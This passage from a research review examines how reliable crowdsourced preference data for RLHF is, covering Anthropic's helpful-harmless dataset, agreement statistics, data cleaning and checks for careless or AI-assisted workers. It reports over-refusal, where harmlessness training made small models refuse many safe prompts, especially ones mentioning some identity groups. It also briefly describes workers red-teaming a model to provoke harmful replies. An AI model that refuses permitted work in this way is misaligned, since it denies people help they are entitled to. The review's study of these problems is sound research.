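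For moral questions, Boerstler and colleagues add that a person who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently on different days without being inconsistent. The result still matters to the patients, so a system trained on such choices needs some way to recognise that the person had no preference.

### When the model of choosing is wrong

Careful, decided people can still look erratic to a preference model that misunderstands what they are choosing. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, studied choices between short stretches of an agent's path through a simple grid world. Developers who learn rewards from such choices usually assume that people prefer the stretch with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how well the agent acted, which they measured by regret:

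regret = value of the start − (rewards along the way + value of the end)

The value of a position is the total reward the agent could still collect from there by acting perfectly. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal, so the start has a value of −5. If the agent takes two steps towards the goal, it collects −2 and ends at a position with a value of −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away, it ends at a position with a value of −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

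Both stretches have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret model uses the same logistic formula with the regret difference of 4, and predicts that 98% of people will choose the stretch towards the goal. In another example, one car is speeding towards a wall but has no penalty yet, while another has escaped with a scrape and received a penalty, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the car about to crash.

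Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted the human choices they collected better than the total-reward model did, and that the rewards learned with it led to behaviour that suited people better. They also proved that unlimited choices made according to regret are enough to recover a reward function equivalent to the true one, whereas choices made according to total reward do not always contain enough information. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions when they see them, which is less likely in unfamiliar tasks. Knox and colleagues suspected that training and page design could also influence whether people judge a decision or its outcome.

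*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that many developers train on real human choices but still assume the total-reward model. If 98 of 100 people choose the path towards the goal over another with the same total reward, that model can explain their choices only as noise or by a difference in rewards that doesn't exist. Removing careless workers would not help, because the error is in the model.

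## Language-model preference datasets built with crowd workers

Chatbot replies are harder to compare than cars or hotels because workers have to read two long texts and decide what makes one better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected about 160,000 such choices, mostly from MTurk workers. Developers have used the released data to train more than 200 models, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Carr et al., 2024).

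### How Anthropic collected its data

Workers exchanged messages with a language model and, at each turn, chose between two replies. The conversation continued from the reply they chose. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In about 118,000 comparisons, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In about 44,000, they tried to provoke harmful answers, such as help planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply.

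For the harmlessness data, workers picked the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from it. The dataset therefore lists the other reply as preferred, even though both could be very harmful. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could push the model as far as possible into bad behaviour. They later concluded that the design had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to continue conversations from the better reply.

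Anthropic recruited American workers with the Masters qualification. It had also tried the general and international MTurk workforce, but spot checks suggested that their data were considerably worse, though nobody studied the difference systematically. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers selected workers by reading their conversations rather than by checking their choices, and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They expected good writers to be good judges of replies too.

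The selected workers joined a chat channel where they could report problems, and Anthropic raised their pay when one version of the model replied more slowly. Anthropic also hired people through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, where it was easier to pay by the hour. MTurk workers produced data much faster and accounted for about 80% of the datasets.

Workers also marked how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally. This probably removed some careless choices along with many close judgments. Like dropping ties, it also makes the workers look more decisive than they were.

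Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. Workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work.

### Volume and variety instead of filtering

Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as worthwhile as a smaller dataset with stricter checks, but they did not collect one to compare. About 20 people supplied most of the early data, so the variety came more from the conversations than from the workers.

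Some results support the approach. The preference model's accuracy rose steadily as the dataset grew. The model also picked the better reply in 86% of comparisons that Anthropic researchers had prepared separately. Another research team had reported an average human score of 75% on the same test. The model had therefore learned something from the workers' choices that applied outside their own conversations.

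The model's three most confident mistakes on that test were all failures of honesty, in which it rated a thorough but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. One answer explained American presidential elections in detail but gave the wrong number of electors. Such mistakes are what one would expect when the training choices come from workers who reward good writing and do not check facts, and collecting more choices from the same workers would not correct them.

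Later evidence is less favourable to large datasets. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on samples of different sizes from four preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Larger samples did not improve results on most tasks. On safety, reward models trained on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than those trained on 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset. But Anthropic's data gave the best results on reasoning tasks at every sample size, so a dataset's suitability for the task mattered more than its size.

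### What 63% agreement implies

Anthropic's researchers later judged about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor and contrasted it with that in earlier projects, including InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

To collect training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors passed a screening test and received training, detailed written instructions and answers to their questions in a shared chat room. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time.

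These percentages can be converted into a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose every comparison has an underlying right answer, and two people each find it with probability *p*, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate *a* is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for *p* gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 63% implies an accuracy of about 75%, 72.6% implies about 84%, and 77.3% implies about 87%. On these assumptions, Anthropic's workers were wrong on about a quarter of the comparisons and OpenAI's contractors on about a sixth.

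The formula treats both people as equally accurate, which may not be true of a researcher and a worker. If their accuracies are *r* and *w*, then 2a − 1 = (2r − 1)(2w − 1). Workers would be right 69% of the time if researchers were right 84% of the time, and 63% of the time if researchers were always right.

A bigger problem is that many comparisons have no right answer. If about three quarters of people prefer one reply and a quarter prefer the other, two people chosen at random will agree 63% of the time without either making a mistake. Agreement would also be 63% if everyone agreed on 26% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. In either case, the "errors" in the calculation would be differences in taste.

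Judges' errors are also correlated when the same things mislead them. Suppose two judges always prefer a confident but false reply, and such replies decide 20% of the pairs. If the judges agree 72.6% of the time overall and err independently on the other 80% of pairs, each is right only about 62% of the time, compared with 84% if all their errors were independent.

If workers and researchers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, a preference model should agree with both groups equally often. Anthropic's model agreed more with the workers, even on comparisons it had not seen in training, which suggests that at least one of these assumptions was wrong. The workers may have shared tastes or habits that the model could learn, or the researchers may have been worse judges of other people's conversations. The model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers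 agreed with them, so training on many choices probably averaged out some individual errors.

### Why the two projects are hard to compare

The 63% figure measures agreement between workers and the company's researchers, while the 72.6% figure measures agreement among contractors who had the same training and instructions. Clear instructions can raise agreement by replacing personal preferences with a rule, as in the earlier example of cautious medical answers.

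The judges also differed in what they knew about the requests. Anthropic's workers had written the requests and knew what they wanted, while the researchers had only the transcript. OpenAI's contractors all judged replies to prompts written mostly by customers, and they could skip any they found very unclear.

The pairs probably differed in difficulty. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Many of these pairs set a reply near the top against one near the bottom, which is an easy choice. Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample was unusually hard, because the preference model's accuracy was several percentage points lower on it than on the full test set. But Anthropic had already dropped the weakest preferences, which should have made agreement easier. The 63% also has a margin of error of about five points, because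 it comes from only 320 comparisons.

The InstructGPT figures are weak evidence for vetting, because the unscreened group agreed more than the screened one. The screening test selected for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text, neither of which necessarily makes people agree. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev's trained students also disagreed on many of Anthropic's items. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the comparisons themselves rather than from careless workers.

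Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward models had learned preferences specific to the contractors who supplied the training data. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data. The models therefore generalized to new contractors, though the test covered only people recruited in the same way.

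### What the "harmless" replies contained

Chehbouni and colleagues read the harmlessness data to find out what the preferred replies were like. They first worked out three categories from 400 conversations, then labelled a random 10% sample of about 42,000 conversations:

- 11.8% were acceptable, because the model refused the request or explained why it was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The model wrote nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it.
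- 43.7% were harmful, for example because the model answered the dangerous request.

These figures do not measure how careful the workers were. A worker who saw two harmful replies and picked the more harmful one had followed the instructions. The replies came from an early model, and often both were harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues labelled the conversations themselves and read each one only once, so it is unclear how often a second reader would have agreed.

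The workers' prompts also varied widely in seriousness. Some workers asked about violent crimes, while one asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The data do not record this difference, so training gives all the prompts equal weight.

To see what models learn from these comparisons, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models with little or no previous safety training. They used the helpfulness data alone, then the full dataset, and then a version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that only sound dangerous.

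| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 34% | 61% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23% | 49% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0% | 1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16% | 44% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17% | 39% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0% | 1% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26% | 63% |
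| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21% | 59% |

Training on the harmlessness data made the models refuse many more unsafe requests, but also many safe ones. On a second test, GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 30% of those that mentioned young people. Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, while "young" and "old" appeared more often in the helpfulness data, so the models may have learned to associate some groups with harm. Filtering out the identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models, but reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three.

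Some of these refusals were apologies for not understanding, which Chehbouni and colleagues counted because they detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's replies after training on the full data and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. A model can learn to give confused replies even when workers' comparisons are accurate, because a confused reply is less harmful than a dangerous one.

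### Checking the choices with reward models

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for wrong choices in the same dataset. They scored each pair with eight reward models that had done well on RewardBench and counted how many of the models gave the higher score to the reply recorded as preferred.

| Reward models that agreed with the recorded choice | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | All data |
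|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

On about 26% of the pairs, at most three of the eight models agreed with the recorded choice. This is not an error rate, because agreement can also be low when the two replies are similarly good. If the models' scores for a pair were effectively random, at most three would agree with the worker 36% of the time, whichever reply the worker had chosen.

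Yeh and colleagues then had three people judge 40 pairs from each row of the table and explain their reasons. These annotators could also answer that both replies were good or both were bad. When no reward model's ranking had matched the worker's choice, the annotators' judgments usually didn't match it either. In one such pair, someone had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the recorded preference was for a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

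In that group, 64% of the cases where the annotators' majority opposed the recorded choice were clear mistakes. The group makes up 7.1% of the dataset, so even if the majority had opposed every choice in it, its clear mistakes would be less than 5% of the whole dataset. Yeh and colleagues later describe the 64% as the share of all human mistakes that fall in this group, but their figures do not show that. The estimate is also rough, since it rests on at most 40 pairs.

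When the annotators called both replies bad, it was usually because both gave harmful advice (39%) or both were wrong or irrelevant (36%). When the annotators disagreed among themselves, only 2% of the cases involved a clear mistake by the original worker. Most disagreements came from different standards for how good a reply had to be, different priorities, or questions that depended on personal taste. The harmlessness data contained many of the pairs with two bad replies, which fits what Chehbouni and colleagues found by reading the conversations.

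### What happened when researchers cleaned the data

Yeh and colleagues used these results to make a cleaned dataset called HH-Clean. They reversed the recorded choice wherever all eight reward models disagreed with it, and deleted the harmlessness pairs where only one to three models agreed with it. They kept the remaining pairs to preserve differences in taste. The shares in the table imply that this reversed about 7% of the choices and deleted about 8% of the pairs.

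They then trained Meta's Llama-3-8B with DPO on the original and the cleaned data, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the two models' replies to 100 prompts. The model trained on HH-Clean won or tied 77% of the time, a higher rate than with any of the ten other cleaning methods they tried. With each of three other training methods, the rate was between 71% and 73%.

The 77% includes ties, so it should not be compared with 50%. If GPT-4o's ratings were ties on 30% of the prompts, two equally good models would each win or tie 65% of the time. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points. The cleaned data probably helped by this measure, but by less than a comparison with 50% would imply.

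A second result is harder to interpret because each model was tested on its own version of the data. The original model correctly predicted 72% of the choices in its test set, while the model trained on HH-Clean predicted 83% in the cleaned version, which was easier. If the original model had matched the recorded choice on a quarter of the reversed pairs and 40% of the deleted ones, it would have scored about 79% on a test set cleaned in the same way, without any retraining. That would account for more than half of the improvement.

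Using models to judge human choices is also circular. Developers train reward models on preference data, including UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from a language model. Yeh and colleagues changed the human choices to match such models more closely, then used another language model to judge whether the result was better. If all these models score direct answers higher, for example, the procedure will treat a worker who likes clarifying questions as unreliable. The trained model will then give more direct answers, and the judging model will probably rate those answers higher.

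Using eight reward models reduces the effect of one model's quirks but does not remove the biases they share. The separate reward model that Yeh and colleagues used as another test may also share these biases. The three human annotators offer some independent support, especially for reversing choices that all eight models opposed. But the study did not include a blind human comparison of the final models' replies, which would have been a better test of whether cleaning the data made the replies more useful to people.

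### Reversing choices on purpose

Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 30% of the choices reversed at random, so they did not have to decide which choices were wrong. The table shows the models' accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy for the same dataset.

| Preference data | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
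| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues concluded that reward models are largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of the choices are reversed. But reporting accuracy as a percentage of a model's best makes the damage look smaller than it is, because guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. If the best accuracy of Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's data was 70%, keeping 78.9% of that would leave it at about 55%, so it would have lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing. The chat version lost much less, perhaps because Meta had already trained it on part of Anthropic's data.

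As the share of reversed choices grew, the models also became less confident, and their predictions moved towards 50%. This matches the dilution formula, in which reversing 30% of the choices turns a true win rate of 90% into 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. Accuracy can therefore stay high while the scores lose information about how much better one reply is than the other. Noise-robust losses aim to restore that information.

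Predictions from models trained on the Anthropic and LMSYS data fell towards 50% fastest, and Shen and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's data may have been noisier from the start. Similarity between replies could also explain the result. In the same study, the two replies in Anthropic's pairs were much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, and a model should be less confident about similar replies even if every worker is careful.

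### Answers without a settled preference

These audits mostly assume that the worker had a preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that many answers do not reflect one. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. Converse called answers from people with no real opinion non-attitudes. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference when asked, so it depends on the wording or what they happen to notice.

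Ghafouri and colleagues tested for both in PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets of ratings from people on Prolific. Neither dataset was collected on MTurk or contains pairwise choices. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful they found each of 150 prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One person rated a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The percentages cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. On about 80% of the near-identical items, people's ratings differed by less than 15 points.

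PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Carelessness may not explain this, because the dataset excluded people who had failed attention checks. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a participant could reasonably have found one wording more alarming than the other.

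Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix suggests a lower figure. In the appendix's simulated panels of five raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when raters were drawn only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they were drawn only from the less consistent half. The figure in the main text appears to be the sum of these two separate tests, which comes to 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

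Even 11% is probably high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts. They aimed to take 64% of them from the three middle levels of harm, where a small change in the panel can easily reverse the majority.

More seriously, the measure of inconsistency can penalize raters for distinguishing between prompts on the same theme. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random groups of prompts. Someone who rates a mild prompt about drugs at 10 and a dangerous one at 90 will look less consistent than someone who rates every prompt about drugs at 80. Removing the "inconsistent" raters may therefore discard careful people. It may also leave a stricter panel, because the "consistent" raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

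Li and colleagues interpret disagreement in the same data as information about people's values. In their analysis, features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings, and the raters' traits and combinations of traits explained about 7%. Some of the remaining variation may come from values the study did not measure and some from people who had no settled view, so both interpretations remain possible.

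Outside researchers cannot run the same consistency tests on Anthropic's data. Each released record contains a conversation with a preferred and a rejected reply but no worker ID, so they cannot check whether the same person would have made the same choice again.

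## Tests of precautions against careless answers

Requesters have to plan consistency tests before they collect any choices, because the tests need a record of who gave each answer. They also have to plan most other precautions in advance. Researchers have tested many of these precautions on surveys but few on pairwise tasks, so some of the effects on pairwise tasks have to be calculated.

### Choosing the workers

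A location filter is simple to apply but easy to get around, because it relies on the address a worker gave Amazon. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on MTurk and Prolific in July and August 2025, accepting only people in the United States with an approval rate above 98%. On MTurk, 41% of participants connected from closely related network addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. These participants may have been working in groups, or one person may have been using several accounts. Recording network addresses can therefore reveal possible problems that a location filter misses, but it reduces workers' privacy.

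The approval rate was once a good filter. Experiments published in 2014 compared 458 American workers above the common 95% threshold with 236 below it. Of the workers above 95%, 2.6% failed at least one of three attention checks, compared with 33.9% of those below. Adding attention checks did not measurably improve the data from workers above the threshold, so the researchers recommended using the filter alone. When they later looked for workers below 90%, they found only 30 in ten days, even after raising the pay from 70 cents to a dollar. They thought bad workers had probably left the platform, but acknowledged that requesters might be approving too much work.

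Later records suggest that requesters approve too many submissions. Hauser, Moss and colleagues report in *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* that researchers using CloudResearch had rejected only 0.5% of 40 million submissions, and that 49% of these researchers had never rejected any. If 10% of submissions were careless and every rejection fell on one of these, requesters would reject only 5% of careless submissions. A worker who submitted only careless work would then still have an approval rate of about 95%.

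A stricter threshold leaves few workers to choose from. Huang and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Jonathan Kummerfeld that answers became much worse below a 99% approval rate and about 2,500 approved tasks. But Hauser and colleagues found that fewer than 3,500 workers on the whole platform had a 99% rate and even 1,000 approved tasks. A high minimum also forces newcomers to work for less selective requesters first. At one minute and five cents per task, 2,500 tasks would take about 42 hours and pay $125. The Masters qualification still identified careful workers in 2024, but it also excluded most newcomers and had not removed position bias in the test by Burghardt and colleagues.

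A vetted list of workers relies on someone else's tests instead of the approval rate. CloudResearch built its list from researchers' reports of bad data, its own surveys with a changing set of test questions, and technical signs such as suspicious locations. Researchers could report workers without withholding their pay. To test the list, Hauser and colleagues gave the same survey to about 300 blocked workers, 300 approved workers, and 300 workers recruited with the usual minimum of 95% approval and 100 tasks.

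| Measure | Blocked | Usual filters | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions answered correctly, out of 6 | 3.57 | 4.61 | 5.25 |
| Attention checks passed, out of 4 | 3.02 | 3.42 | 3.87 |
| Implausible answers about the price of a soda | 35.8% | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Effect of the wording of a moral dilemma | 21 points | 43 points | 62 points |

The moral dilemma is the closest of these to a pairwise task, because workers chose between two options. They decided whether to kill one person to save five, in a scenario worded as either pulling a lever or pushing a bystander in front of a trolley. If the approved and ordinary workers differed only because some ordinary workers ignored the wording, about 31% of the ordinary workers ignored it. By the same calculation, about a third of the blocked workers responded to the wording, so blocking also excluded people who could have given useful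 answers.

Five of the six authors worked for CloudResearch, but the independent comparison by Douglas and colleagues pointed the same way.

Requesters can also test comprehension before the main task. Xu and Malkin asked a multiple-choice question about a paragraph in their survey. Of the participants they suspected of using a language model, 67% answered correctly, compared with 91% of the others. They suspected 84% of their MTurk sample. If the same pass rates applied to a similar group of workers, screening with one question would only reduce the share of suspects from 84% to 79%.

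A longer practice round gives more evidence about each annotator. For the preference dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), every annotator first completed ten practice conversations and gave a written reason for each choice. The organisers removed more than 350 annotators who failed several quality or performance checks over the project. They did not compare the results with those of untrained annotators, so the benefit of the practice round is unknown. OpenAI's experience also suggests caution, because contractors who had not taken its screening test agreed with one another more than those who had passed it.

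Better pay and fair treatment seem to speed up recruitment, but the evidence that they improve answers is weaker. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015) reports an MTurk experiment in which employers with good reputations attracted workers twice as fast as those with bad ones, but got work of the same quality. Huang and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that unusually high pay, such as a dollar for a very short task, encourages cheating. There are good ethical reasons to pay workers properly, whether or not it improves their answers.

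### Gold comparisons

*Users as Annotators* (2025) lists tasks with known answers, such as gold comparisons, among the standard ways to estimate reliability. In a study of taste, requesters can use pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, such as a clear reply to a question paired with nonsense.

If workers must get at least four of five gold comparisons right, a worker who guesses at random passes with probability (5 + 1)/32, or 19%. A careful worker who is right 95% of the time passes with probability 0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or 98%. The table also includes a worker who reads half the pairs and guesses on the rest, for an accuracy of 72.5%.

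| Gold comparisons | Correct answers required | Random responder passes | Half-attentive worker passes | Careful worker passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 58% | 98% |
| 5 | 5 | 3% | 20% | 77% |
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 45% | 99% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1% | 4% | 60% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.6% | 32% | 99.7% |

Demanding a perfect score fails many careful workers, so it works better to add more comparisons and allow a few mistakes. Half-attentive workers are much harder to remove than workers who answer at random.

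If 30% of workers answer at random and the rest answer carefully, a test that requires four correct answers on five gold comparisons reduces the share of random responders to about 8%. Requiring eight correct answers out of ten reduces it to about 2%. A true win rate of 80% would be measured as 71% without a test, 78% after the first test and 79% after the second.

Workers spend time on gold comparisons, whose answers the requester already knows. Suppose ten of every 50 comparisons are gold, workers must answer eight of those correctly, and the requester pays everyone. The earlier formula for close pairs then implies that the test increases the useful information by about 10% when 30% of workers are random responders, but reduces it by about 13% when only 10% are. In the second case, the requester would do better to buy more votes. The test breaks even when about 22% of workers are random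 responders. Even below that share, it reduces the shrinkage of the score gaps, which extra votes cannot do.

Requesters can reduce the share of paid answers used for gold comparisons by spreading the comparisons over more work. Ten gold comparisons among a worker's first 500 answers are only 2% of the total, but a careless worker then contributes for longer before the requester notices.

Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, used gold comparisons in an MTurk task about similarity, not preference. Workers saw an object, such as a necktie, and chose which of two others was more like it. Each task contained 50 comparisons and took about two minutes. Many answers in the first trials looked random, but a small number of people gave the vast majority of the bad answers.

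Tamuz and colleagues then made 20% of the comparisons gold, required workers to have completed at least 48 tasks with a 95% approval rate, and limited how many tasks one person could do in a day. Their program automatically picked the gold comparisons from those on which workers agreed overwhelmingly. Ordinary comparisons would have made poor tests, because two workers agreed on only 68% of random comparisons of neckties. They reported that the gold comparisons were effective at detecting and reducing cheating, but gave no before-and-after figures. They also did not test each precaution separately, so it is unclear how much the approval filter or the daily limit contributed.

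### Limits on work per person

At two minutes per task, one person could complete 240 of these tasks, or 12,000 comparisons, in an eight-hour day. A limit of ten tasks a day would reduce that to 500 comparisons. A cap limits the damage from a careless worker whom the other checks miss and keeps one careful person's tastes from dominating the data.

Workers can return every day under a daily limit, so a study that takes weeks also needs a limit on each worker's total. Limits slow down collection and leave less evidence for judging each worker. Anthropic instead relied heavily on about 20 workers. No controlled test has compared these approaches on preference data.

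### Reversed repeats and randomised sides

When a pair comes back with the sides swapped, someone who always clicks left contradicts every earlier choice, and a random responder contradicts half. If a careful worker chooses A with probability *p* each time, the chance of a contradiction is

2*p*(1 − *p*)

A requester can check for careless answers by showing a pair twice, with the sides swapped the second time, and seeing whether the worker chooses the same item. If a careful worker chooses one of the items with probability *p* each time, independently, the two answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 9.5% when *p* is 95% but 32% when *p* is 80%, so repeating a close pair would make many careful workers look unreliable. Suppose a requester repeats five pairs and allows one contradiction. A worker who answers at random passes 19% of the time, and one who always clicks left never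 passes. A careful worker passes 93% of the time if the pairs are easy enough for *p* to be 95%, but only 49% of the time if *p* is 80%.

Close pairs are still worth repeating to measure how stable people's preferences are, as Boerstler and colleagues did, but requesters should not use the results to exclude anyone. Repeats should be far enough apart that workers do not remember their first answer.

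Workers can pass a repeat test and still misunderstand the question. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of one person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Both answer consistently but judge different things. Asking people how they understood the question can reveal this.

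Randomising and recording which side each option appears on takes almost no effort and, as the earlier examples showed, keeps a habit of clicking left or right from reversing the result.

### Attention checks and time limits

A check that tells workers to pick a named option is easier to write than a good gold comparison. But someone answering at random between two options passes half the time, so one check is not enough. Experienced workers also learn to recognise checks that researchers reuse.

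In the test of CloudResearch's list, blocked workers passed three of the four attention checks on average, even though their answers did not show several well-known experimental effects. Only 72% of the workers recruited with the usual filters passed all four checks, whereas 80% to 90% of such workers had passed every check in earlier research. Kay found many contradictory answers even after using an approval filter and then removing 61% of the sample with attention and timing checks.

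There is even less evidence for time limits. Many of the workers surveyed by Huang and colleagues waited out a minimum time. A maximum time can cause careful workers to lose their pay, and one respondent described putting in "a great deal of conscientious effort" before the time expired. Xu and Malkin found that suspected users of language models took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for others, although the difference was not statistically clear. Removing the fastest participants would therefore have missed most of the suspects. Response times are more useful for catching impossibly fast answers, such as a comparison of two long texts made in one second.

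### Workers who use language models

Classic attention checks are designed to catch people who do not read, so a language model can pass them by reading the page and following the instructions. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, had three small open models complete a mock survey on their own. The models passed the embedded attention checks in every run and also did well on choices between two images in random positions. Gold comparisons also fail to detect a model when it can easily identify the right answer.

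Newer checks examine how participants enter their answers. Xu and Malkin recorded what 250 participants typed, copied and pasted. They suspected language model use if a participant copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using a language model. Among those who took the basic survey, 84% of the MTurk workers and 8% of the Prolific participants met at least one of these criteria.

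The researchers had no proof of what each person had done, and some of the people they suspected may only have used a chatbot to polish their own writing. But other answers support the classification. The table leaves out participants who could not paste text.

| Answer | Suspected users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Used more than one word for the shape of a red ball | 41% | 6% |
| Chose a scientist as an ideal dinner guest | 35% | 1% |
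| Answered the comprehension question correctly | 67% | 91% |

The last row is the most relevant to pairwise choices. All the models that Xu and Malkin tried answered the comprehension question correctly, so workers who got it wrong were probably not using a model for that question. Xu and Malkin suggest that some workers pasted model-written text into the open-ended questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. A pasted explanation is a reason to distrust a worker's choices, even though it doesn't show how the worker made them.

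Counting how often participants left the survey page was much less useful. It classified 80% of participants correctly, but calling everyone honest would have been right for 77%.

Preventing the use of language models was harder than detecting it. Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting for 51 MTurk workers, and 29% of the workers gave irrelevant answers or replied "yes" or "no" to questions that needed more. At least 27% may still have used a model. On Prolific, the share of people suspected of using AI was 8% without a request not to use it and zero with one, but with 50 people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. The larger experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues offers better evidence that such requests help, at least in combination with other measures.

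Asking participants not to use AI may also deter AI agents from completing surveys on their own. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested web-browsing agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity. Google's agent refused every survey. When the survey included a request not to use AI, Anthropic's agent refused all 30 times and Perplexity's completed the survey 7 times. Across all versions of the survey, the agents reported using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed. Newer agents may behave differently, and workers could instruct an agent to lie.

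*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) compared human answers to three real surveys with answers generated by language models. Existing detectors easily recognised straightforward use of a model, but performed close to chance when an AI agent imitated a whole respondent. Combining several signs from each respondent's behaviour raised the average detection score by 0.14 over the best existing detector, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Workers could avoid any one of these signs by changing their instructions to the model, so no single sign is reliable on its own.

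Most of these methods need written text, so a click-only task would have to add a written question. *Cultivating Pluralism* asked for a written reason for 28% of the choices in its dataset and removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted them in, or seemed to have used AI. Written questions also tempt workers to use a chatbot, so one or two short ones may be a reasonable compromise, though nobody has tested how many a pairwise task needs.

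### Excluding workers afterwards

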